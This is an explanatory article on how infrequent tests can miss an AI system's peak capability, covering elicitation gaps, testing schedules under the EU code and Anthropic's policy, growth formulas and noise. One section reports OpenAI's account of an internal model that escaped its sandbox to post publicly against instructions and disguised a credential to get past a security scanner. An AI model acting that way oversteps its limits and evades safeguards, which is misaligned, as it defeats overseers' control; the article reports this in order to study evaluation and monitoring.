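# Estimating an AI system's peak capability from infrequent tests

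## What is a peak capability, and why can tests miss it?

The peak capability of an AI system is the highest performance it could reach at any moment in a stated period, under the best test conditions within a stated budget. Nobody observes this peak directly. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers test a system a few times, under a few sets of conditions, and the highest score they record is the observed maximum. It can fall short of the peak because the system was stronger when nobody was testing it, or because the test failed to bring out all that the system could do. Meteorologists who track hurricanes and hydrologists who track floods have the same difficulty because their instruments take readings only occasionally, and the highest value may lie between two readings.

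### How developers train and test AI systems

Today's leading AI systems are built around large language models. These models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training usually starts with a long phase of learning to predict text. Shorter phases of fine-tuning follow, in which developers adjust the weights further using either worked examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, and a released model is a checkpoint that the developer has chosen to offer to users.

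An evaluation, or test, sets a system some tasks and scores the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls one attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. Many current tests evaluate agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps and can run commands or search the web. An agent needs a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. As Anthropic notes, an agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together. The harness is part of the test setup, which is everything about a test except the model's weights: prompts, tools, harness, number of attempts, scoring rule, and token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and produce on a task.

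Most tests are scored by the percentage of tasks solved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a different unit, the time horizon. METR, the research organisation behind the paper, keeps a running list of results. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI agent on each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people take. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter. Time horizons describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. They are also not sharp limits. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time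 on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Capability as a function of moment and setup

Let C(t, s) stand for the score that a system would get on a given set of tasks at moment t under test setup s, averaged over many repeated runs. The average matters because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. For a period T and a budget B:

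peak(T, B) = the maximum of C(t, s) over every moment t in T and every setup s that is available at that moment and costs no more than B.

"Peak" has no fixed meaning until someone states both the period T and the budget B. A longer period or a larger budget can raise the maximum but never lower it. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026), a study of language models whose stored memory changes as they work, offers a precedent for stating the period. It defines forgetting as the best accuracy on a task within a window of memory updates minus the accuracy at the window's end, so the size of the loss depends on the window's length. An exact calculation would require testing every intermediate state of the memory, which takes a lot of computation, so the study uses an approximation.

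The budget can matter as much as the period. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that one recent model's 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around 4 hours with 50 million. Both figures can be correct because they describe performance under different budgets. AISI recommends that testers publish a capability curve, which plots the score against the computation the system may spend on each task, and it treats any score taken while the curve is still rising as a lower bound. It still capped its trend measurements at 2.5 million tokens because, without a cap, the latest models solved so many tasks that no time horizon could be calculated. Testers also need to state whether a budget is in tokens or money, since the same amount of money buys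 more tokens each year as token prices fall.

The scoring rule has to stay fixed while the other parts of the setup vary, because otherwise the peak would always be the score under the most lenient rule. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its trials. It has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three trials, and about a 98% chance of succeeding in at least one. A usable statement of a peak would therefore be something like "the highest share of these 100 tasks that the released model could solve in a single attempt, between January and June, with at most 10 million tokens per task."

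### Three different peaks

People use "peak" for three situations in which capability changes over time for different reasons.

A model's weights change during a training run, and its performance can fall as well as rise. *Hubble* (2025), a project on how language models memorise text, tested checkpoints every 2,000 training steps up to step 48,000. The models' recall of certain repeated passages rose while the passages were appearing in the training data, peaked when the last of them had appeared, and then decayed. A single test at the end of training would have missed the peak. This result concerns memorised text, so it is weak evidence about general skill.

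For reasoning, the evidence comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned small open models, saved eight checkpoints per run, and counted the questions that some checkpoint had answered correctly but the final one got wrong. On average across three question sets, these made up 20.5% to 32.3% of the questions, depending on the model and the training method. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, one model's final checkpoint answered 39.7% of the questions correctly, while 58.7% had been answered correctly by at least one checkpoint. The larger number combines the successes of all the checkpoints, so the best single checkpoint scored somewhere between the two. Another of the sets, GPQA-Diamond, is poor evidence of lost skill because its questions are multiple-choice with four options. Eight independent blind guesses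 would include the right option about 90% of the time, which is more than any of the models managed across its checkpoints. The mathematics sets are better evidence, with losses of 15 to 19 points on OlympiadBench and 6 to 30 on MATH-500.

A fall in the overall score seems to be less common than this turnover on individual questions. Li and colleagues also compared thirteen fine-tuned models with the models they started from, and eleven scored higher on OlympiadBench. The other two, both small models, fell from 18.7% to 11.7% and from 29.8% to 24.7%.

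A released model's weights are fixed, so C(t, s) does not change for any given setup, but the number of available setups grows. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an early case. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws in a security benchmark, then 71% in a single attempt after another team built a better harness. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses this problem for models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can hardly match the work of the entire research community that will keep improving the tools, so the post proposes that developers forecast these improvements or rerun their tests as methods advance. Rerunning tests helps most while the weights are still on the developer's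 own servers, because the developer can then respond to a bad result.

The last case is the best system in existence, whichever that is. Among public models, peak capability jumps with each strong release and rises slowly in between as tools improve. The best model may differ from task to task, since AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. METR also warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. As of its May 2026 update, the list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Developers also hold new models for some time before release, so the peak among all existing systems rises before the peak among public ones.

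During a training run, capability may peak partway through, and only closely spaced tests will find that peak. For a released model, or for the frontier as a whole, capability rarely falls while old models and tools remain available. The latest value is therefore usually the highest, and the main danger is that the last test is out of date.

### How a peak of 80 becomes a report of 67

An invented example shows how an observed maximum comes about. Over three months of training, a model's true peak on some set of tasks is 80 points out of 100. Nobody tests it at that moment. The nearest checkpoint that the testers do examine could reach 76 with the best setup within the budget. Their actual setup, with a plain harness and a hurried prompt, brings out 65. On the day of the test luck adds 2, and the report gives 67:

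80 − 4 − 11 + 2 = 67

The 4 points are the timing gap, the part of the peak missed because no test took place when capability was highest. The 11 points are the elicitation gap, the part missed because of the test setup. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The 2 points are noise, which raised the score in this case, so the reported result is 13 points below the peak although the two gaps add up to 15. On another day, noise might have lowered the score by 2 points instead.

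Noise is not always so small relative to the gaps. METR (2026) reported that the error bars on its time horizons had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and were wider for models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which had begun to saturate the benchmark. With a factor-of-two error, a measured horizon of four hours could reflect a true horizon of anywhere from two to eight hours.

The split between timing and elicitation also depends on the order in which the gaps are measured. Suppose the testers' plain setup would have drawn 68 points from the model at its peak. Changing the setup first and then the moment gives an elicitation gap of 12 (from 80 to 68) and a timing gap of 3 (from 68 to 65). The total is 15 in either order, but the parts differ because a good setup adds more at one checkpoint than at another, and there is no neutral way to assign the difference. In practice,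 the testers' larger problem is that the only score they ever see is 67.

### Peak, typical and reliable performance

A system's peak capability is what it can do at its best, which may be far better than what it usually does or what it does every time. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this gap when only the wording of a question changes. They had a language model rephrase each benchmark question in several ways and discarded any version that failed automatic checks for identical meaning. The tested models then answered with random sampling switched off, so that any change in an answer came from the wording. The results below are for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and for two OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed.

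| Share of questions answered correctly | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Under every wording | 58.5% | 40.2% |
| On average across wordings | 73.7% | 55.8% |
| Under the original wording | 76.3% | 56.6% |
| Under at least one wording | 85.7% | 72.2% |

The ordinary benchmark score is close to the average, so it describes typical performance well. It overstates reliable performance by 16 to 18 points and understates the best case by 9 to 16. Faghih and colleagues describe the best-case figure as an approximate upper bound on what a model knows, but wordings they didn't try could push it higher. The best-case figure also lets the successful wording differ from question to question, much as the pooled checkpoints did in the training runs. To benefit from the best case, a user has to recognise the right answer among several wrong ones. That is hard with obscure facts and easy with attack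 software, because it either works or does not.

### Why thresholds depend on the peak

Several AI developers have safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Suppose such a rule takes effect at 75 points. The model in the invented example could reach 80, but its reported score of 67 would not trigger the rule. Typical performance is a poor guide to the danger because an attacker can retry, improve the harness and keep the one attempt that works. A company that runs a customer-service agent, by contrast, cares far more about how often the agent fails.

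Barnett and Thiergart describe a failure in which a dangerous capability emerges between scheduled tests. A missed peak may do no harm if the model is still in training and nobody uses the checkpoint, though they point out that training and internal use of a powerful model could themselves be dangerous, even before release. Rule-makers can allow for missed capability by keeping a safety margin between the measured score and the danger threshold. In the invented example, a margin of 13 points would be enough, so any score of 62 or more would count as a crossing. We can work out that margin only because the example gives the true peak.

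## How often are AI systems tested, and what changes between tests?

A safety margin has to cover whatever capability a model gains between tests, so its size depends on how often developers test. As of late 2026, two sets of voluntary rules, a European code of practice and Anthropic's own policy, don't fix the number of days between tests. They set deadlines of up to six months for reports, but a report can rely on older test results.

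### Trigger points in the European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", a legal category meant for the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the testing rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying law was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

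The code distinguishes light evaluations from full assessments. Companies run the light ones, such as automated test suites, throughout a model's life, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in writing. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, a widening of user access, an increase in the computation available for answering, or a new affordance (something the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as running commands). The code sets no number for any of these, so one company could comply by testing every month and another by testing only when a training phase ends.

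Light evaluations also don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations, including those for elicitation. A company that tests often may therefore be relying mostly on its weaker tests, which shorten the time between measurements but can still fall well short of eliciting the system's peak capability.

A company must complete a full assessment of a model before putting it on the EU market. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text, also requires the company to repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples include further training after the main run, access to additional tools, and an increase in the computation the model may use while running. If the company makes such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering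 the change to customers. For changes that come from elsewhere, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of them.

The code also requires a company to send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, based on a full assessment. The company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model is coming within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an accepted reference model. The first exemption is awkward because a company that hasn't retested a model has limited means of knowing whether its capabilities have changed. Companies can also reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The six-month rule therefore guarantees a new judgement about the model, but some of the scores behind it may be much older.

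### Reports every three to six months

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from 8 July 2026 commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers of all the company's publicly released models, along with any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic introduced this interval when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, lists it among the new commitments.

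The reports are not tied to model releases. Each one describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A report published on 1 January with a coverage date of 2 December need not cover a slightly better model that Anthropic releases on 3 December. The next report may not appear until 1 July, nearly seven months after the release. Anthropic issues a separate document, the system card, with new models, so the public would have some information in the meantime. But the regular review of overall risk could lag well behind the models in use.

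When Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model outside the normal cycle. For a model in internal use, the company has 30 days to do this after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or from automated research. If the company took two months to recognise that a model had reached that level of risk, it could publish the analysis three months after the model reached it without breaking the rule.

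These deadlines do not determine when a test must take place. Each Risk Report must include evidence about the capabilities of the models it covers, including evaluations, but the policy sets no interval between evaluations. Anthropic also states that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold.

### Earlier rules spaced tests by computation

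Developers' first safety policies tried to set fixed intervals between tests, measured mainly in computation. In an account of its original 2023 policy, Anthropic described testing for dangerous capabilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute.

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), now replaced, effective compute has risen by a factor of K if a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with K times the training computation. The gain can come from more hardware or better algorithms. Anthropic called the concept fairly new and said that how to measure it was an open research question.

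Under that policy, Anthropic had to test a model comprehensively once it reached four times the effective compute of the last model tested that way, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The second limit used calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for the effect of better prompts and harnesses. The company aimed to finish testing within about a month of reaching either limit.

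How long a compute rule leaves between tests depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a rule that calls for a test at every K-fold increase produces one every

12 × ln K ÷ ln g months.

Anthropic's 2026 policy gives the example of a year in which computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so g is 9. Under OpenAI's doubling rule, a test would then be due about every 3.8 months. Under a fourfold rule, one would be due about every 7.6 months, so Anthropic's six-month limit would come first. At twice that rate of progress, which the policy equates with roughly an 81-fold gain in a year, the intervals would shrink to 1.9 and 3.8 months.

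A rule based on the calendar alone does not adjust to how fast effective compute grows. In the six months between tests, effective compute triples at the slower pace and grows ninefold at the faster one. This is a weakness of moving from compute-based spacing to reports at fixed intervals, although the rules for early updates when a model is significantly more capable partly offset it.

The older rules were hard to follow. In a review of its first year under the 2023 policy, available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation. Anthropic then doubled the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed elicitation. More time for each round can reveal more of what a model can do when tested, but it also leaves more time for capability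 to grow unseen before the next round.

### Leaving a margin, or testing the finished model

Schedules like these follow one of two designs. A developer can test a model partway through its development and require the result to be far enough below the danger threshold that the model won't cross it before the next test. Or it can wait and test the exact model it is about to release.

The margin has to cover a lot of growth. Suppose the last comprehensively tested model has 1 unit of effective compute and a new training run continues to 15 units. Under the fourfold rule, tests are due at 4 units and 16 units. The run ends before the second test, with 3.75 times the effective compute of the last tested checkpoint. If effective compute grows in proportion to the computation spent, that checkpoint came only 27% of the way through the run. The six-month limit or the company's Responsible Scaling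 Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could force another test, but the compute rule alone would not.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer to allow for growth in capability between tests. In its review, the company admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict how far away a threshold was. It relied instead on observation and rough forecasts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

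The 2025 policy kept a margin but no longer specified its size. Anthropic would informally forecast how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would score in the next round of tests. If a model scored just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. That shortens the interval between tests instead of widening the margin, with the advantage that the company doesn't need to know how fast the capability is rising.

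Testing the finished model avoids the problem of growth during training. The developer tests the same weights that customers will use, so there is no timing gap for that checkpoint on the day of release. But by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks, and a full round of elicitation has to fit into the time left before launch. The result also becomes outdated as tools improve.

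The European code uses both designs. It requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The code sets no figure for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the next risk level, and describe in general terms how they plan to develop the current model over the next six months. The margin is supposed to take past accuracy into account, but hardly any record of it exists yet. If companies make these forecasts honestly, regulators could build that record by comparing the forecasts with what happened.

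### Which version of the model gets tested

One model name can cover several versions at once. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure in a table of scores. A "helpful-only" version, without this training, may complete the same task. A developer that tests only the refusing version learns about its safeguards but may learn very little about what the model could do without them.

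Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this by assuming that attackers might steal the weights or find prompts that get around the safeguards. It required testing models without safety mechanisms, and with at least some basic fine-tuning to reduce refusals and improve tool use. The European code asks companies to report how scores compare across model versions and test settings, and to compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the fully elicited model.

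A report on peak capability needs to state which version produced each score. If a developer tests four snapshots and publishes the last one's score, the figure describes that snapshot. If it publishes the best of the four, the figure is closer to a peak, but luck is more likely to have inflated it, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Readers who don't know which score the developer published can't tell how well it describes the released model.

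### What can change between two tests

Developers may fine-tune the weights further, and they don't always give the updated model a new name. The European code treats this as a reason for a new assessment only if the change is material, which leaves the developer to decide how many small updates add up to a large one. Anthropic's fourfold rule addressed this problem in principle by comparing every model with the last one that was comprehensively tested. Two successive doublings would have triggered a test, even though neither would have alone.

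The tools and the budget may change too. A company can connect a model to a web browser, let it run for a day instead of an hour, or let other firms build it into their products. The code lists all three kinds of change, along with better test methods, as possible grounds for an updated report.

The information available to a model may also change between tests. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, provided an example in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how one of the company's internal models found a better way to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and posted it to the contest's public code repository. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One came from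 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the post and used the method while the company Prime Intellect was evaluating the model. Opus could not have had that help in a test a few weeks earlier, even though its weights and the task were the same.

Access to a model may also widen between tests, from a few researchers to a whole company and then to the public, with each step bringing new tasks and more determined users. Much of this happens before release, so a testing schedule that starts at the release date misses it. That is why Anthropic's reports have to cover some internal models and review past decisions to use them internally.

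### OpenAI's long-running model

The same OpenAI account, published on 20 July 2026, describes a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff monitored access to the model, and during this internal use they saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

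The public post in the NanoGPT contest was one example. OpenAI had told the model to share its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post to the public repository. To do so, it had to escape its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and it found a weakness after about an hour. Earlier models had given up at that point, and a test that ended after 30 minutes would have recorded no escape.

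In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the code contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so that the full credential never appeared in the code being scanned. In both its reasoning and its comments to the user, the model stated openly that it did this to get past the scanner. A check on individual actions can miss such a plan, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

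OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, gave users more ways to inspect a session, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

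This is one company's description of its own model, without failure rates, and the replays could not reproduce the original sessions exactly. It also concerns the model's inclinations as much as its abilities, so it does not show how many points a capability test had missed. It is good evidence for a narrower point, that tests from a period when models stopped sooner did not capture what a more persistent model would do with more time. Running the same tests more often would probably not have helped, because their tasks were too short.

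OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use. Such use works only if the early users are few and the company can withdraw access, because those users are exposed to the failures they discover.

### How long outside testers get

Outside organisations can check a developer's results, but they often have limited access to the model and little time to test it. Short testing periods encourage simple setups, and testers may not be able to repeat a test when the harness breaks or a score looks wrong.

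The European code requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after a model's release. This covers the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where it exists. Models that count as similarly safe to others are exempt. The code sets no minimum number of days for this access. Except in unusual cases, a company may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, after it learns of them.

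In a full external review under Anthropic's 2026 policy, outside reviewers receive the Risk Report with few or no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. These reviewers are a different group from outside testers. They assess the company's evidence and reasoning, and the policy does not require the company to let them run the model. Such a review could catch a weak argument or a missing test, but it would be less likely to reveal a capability that Anthropic's own tests had failed to bring out.

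Publishing the results adds a further delay. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart of time horizons on 8 May, between five and ten weeks later. In April, anyone using the chart to judge the strongest existing system saw a maximum lower than one METR had already measured.

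## How far can the best test score be from the true peak?

How much capability a series of tests can miss depends on the time between tests and how capability changes during that time. If capability grows steadily or peaks smoothly, a tester who knows the rate of change can calculate the most that the tests could miss. If capability can jump suddenly, the time between tests doesn't limit how much they could miss. Scores also contain random error, so the highest published score can be above or below the true peak.

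### Steady growth

Suppose a system's level doubles every T months and testers measure it every D months. By the time the next test is due, the level has risen since the last one by a factor of

2^(D ÷ T).

If the level doubles every four months, it can rise about 1.7-fold between quarterly tests and 2.8-fold between half-yearly ones. These worst cases occur just before the next test. Halfway through the interval, the factors are about 1.3 and 1.7.

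The four-month figure comes from estimates of how fast time horizons double. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that time horizons on cybersecurity tasks doubled every 4.7 months, using results from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. Each estimate is a curve fitted to the most capable models at the time, so these rates describe progress across successive frontier models. A model could improve much faster or slower during a single training run. The formula also averages out the jumps that come with each release.

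Growth rates change too. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months for the same kind of cybersecurity task. Anyone who chose to test every six months on that basis would have allowed for 1.7-fold growth between tests, but a four-month doubling time would have produced 2.8-fold growth.

Progress may have sped up again more recently, at least at one company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons sped up in the same way, an interval that used to allow 1.5-fold growth would now allow about 2.3-fold growth, or 3.4-fold at the top of the range. METR cautioned that its measure relies on tasks that are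 easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate growth in practical ability. He points to data on OpenAI's own research work, where the 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. The right growth rate depends on what the danger threshold measures. If the threshold is a benchmark score, the developer needs the benchmark's growth rate, even if ability on messy real work is rising more slowly.

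### The interval that a safety margin allows

A developer can turn the growth formula around to find how long it may wait between tests. Let m be the danger threshold divided by the highest measured level at which the developer is still willing to carry on. Growth uses up the whole margin after

D = T × log₂ m months.

| Margin (m) | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
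|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.7 months | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
| 2-fold | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3-fold | 12.7 months | 6.3 months | 3.2 months |
| 4-fold | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |

These intervals are upper limits because the developer also needs time to run the tests and act on the results. If that takes a month, a twofold margin with a four-month doubling time allows three months between tests instead of four.

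The margin has to cover measurement error as well as growth. If weak elicitation or random error means the true level could be e times the measured one, the allowed interval shrinks to T × log₂(m ÷ e). METR's historical error bars of about a factor of two would use up a twofold margin, so no testing schedule would be safe, however frequent.

For recent models, the error can be larger than several months of growth. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). With a doubling every four months, a horizon would take almost ten months to grow from 12 hours to 66. Like Claude Opus 4.5, the model had begun to saturate the benchmark, so testing it again a month later on the same tasks would not have narrowed the interval. METR was working to add more long tasks, but these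 are expensive to calibrate. As of January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

### A smooth peak between two tests

Capability can also rise and then fall, as it sometimes does during training. Near a smooth peak of height C* at time t*, a parabola is a reasonable description of the score:

C(t) = C* − a(t − t*)²

The constant a sets how sharply the score falls on either side of the peak. If tests are D days apart and the peak lies between two of them, the nearer test is at most D/2 days away. The largest possible shortfall is therefore a(D/2)², or aD²/4. If the peak is equally likely to be anywhere between the two tests, the squared distance to the nearer test averages D²/12, so the average shortfall is aD²/12.

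With a = 0.02 points per day squared and tests every 30 days, the largest shortfall is 4.5 points and the average is 1.5. Halving the interval quarters both figures, to about 1.1 and 0.4 points. The invented model with a true peak of 80 had a timing gap of 4 points, which on this curve means that the nearest tested checkpoint was about 14 days from the peak.

The gap between the best test score and the true peak can be larger when the peak is less regular. Suppose the score falls four times as sharply as it rises, with a = 0.08 after the peak. The gap is then largest when the peak comes 20 days after one test and 10 days before the next, which puts both scores 8 points below the peak. If the score instead rises in a straight line at r points a day and then abruptly falls at the same rate, the largest gap is rD/2, so halving the interval only halves it.

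These limits assume that the peak lies between two tests. A peak before the first test or after the last can be any distance above the nearest score. Testers also rarely know *a* in advance, and they can't learn it from one or two scores.

### Sudden jumps

If a model gains 40 points overnight, the best test score can be 40 points below the true peak whether tests are weekly or yearly. Testing more often only limits how long the gain can go unnoticed. If tests are D days apart, that time is at most D days, and D/2 days on average if the jump is equally likely at any time.

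Scores can change abruptly from one model to the next. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the attack. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that reached an end, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. A router error made the network somewhat easier than AISI had intended by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

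On other tests, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra still looks large, but much smaller than a rise from 0% to 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 27% to 59% on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. On the medium-difficulty challenges of another suite, FrontierCyber, the success rate rose from 15% to 30%.

All-or-nothing scoring may account for part of the difference. If an attack needs 32 steps in a row, each with the same independent chance of success, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 99% it completes 73%. Gradual progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden breakthrough in the final result. *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) makes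 a similar point about tests that accept only an exact answer and give no credit for correct steps. A tester who records the steps completed has a better chance of predicting a breakthrough.

Hillebrandt proposed that developers shorten the interval between automated tests as training computation grows, and stop the run if scores jump. His plan would catch a jump sooner but would not make it smaller. It would also produce many more comparisons, and some would look like jumps by chance, so he suggested a statistical correction for repeated testing.

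When capability jumps, the safety margins that developers base on average growth can be too small. The research organisation Epoch AI combined results from many cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. A margin of six months' average growth would have been too small for that model.

### Why the highest noisy score is too high

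If a developer tests several equally capable checkpoints, their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest score will be the one that luck raised the most. The error from reporting that score depends on the number of tests and on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each of 280 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

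| Checkpoints tested | Average excess of the highest score, in standard errors | With a standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 6.1 points |

The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors. If one checkpoint is clearly better than the others, it will usually score highest even without a lucky error, and the bias will be smaller. Errors that affect every checkpoint equally, such as those from a set of tasks that happens to be easy, don't change which one scores highest, so they are not part of this bias.

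More frequent testing therefore reduces the error from missing the peak but increases the error from picking the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose capability again follows the parabola with a = 0.02, over three months of training, and every score has a standard error of 3 points. If the peak falls midway between two monthly tests, the highest monthly score will be about 2.8 points below the true peak on average. With daily tests the timing gap almost disappears, but the highest of roughly 90 scores will typically be about 5 points above the true peak. A developer can correct much of this overestimate by retesting the checkpoint with the highest score and reporting only the new score, which wasn't selected for being high.

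In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied how much scores vary between neighbouring checkpoints, using open models and 30 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of models with one billion weights varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the final 30 checkpoints of training. If all 30 were equally capable and their scores followed a normal distribution, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, and the best checkpoint's score would be about 0.8 or 0.9 points too high.

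In their study, averaging the scores of several late checkpoints made comparisons between models more reliable. The researchers ranked training datasets by the results of small models and checked whether the ranking held for larger models. Averaging raised the agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% on the combined score for all 30 benchmarks. But averaging also flattens a real peak that lasts only a few checkpoints.

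Heineman and colleagues also replaced pass-or-fail scores with a finer measure based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer. On most benchmarks, this made the differences between good and bad models larger relative to the noise. The results come from models with at most 32 billion weights answering fairly short questions. Scores are probably much noisier for agents that work for hours and get only a few attempts at each task.

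Noise can also produce a high score in two ways. A checkpoint may have had a lucky run, in which case its advantage disappears on a repeat test. Or its weights may happen to suit those particular questions, in which case it will keep doing well on them but have no advantage on new ones. The second kind of high score counts as a real peak if the claim is about that fixed set of questions, but not if it is about the broader skill.

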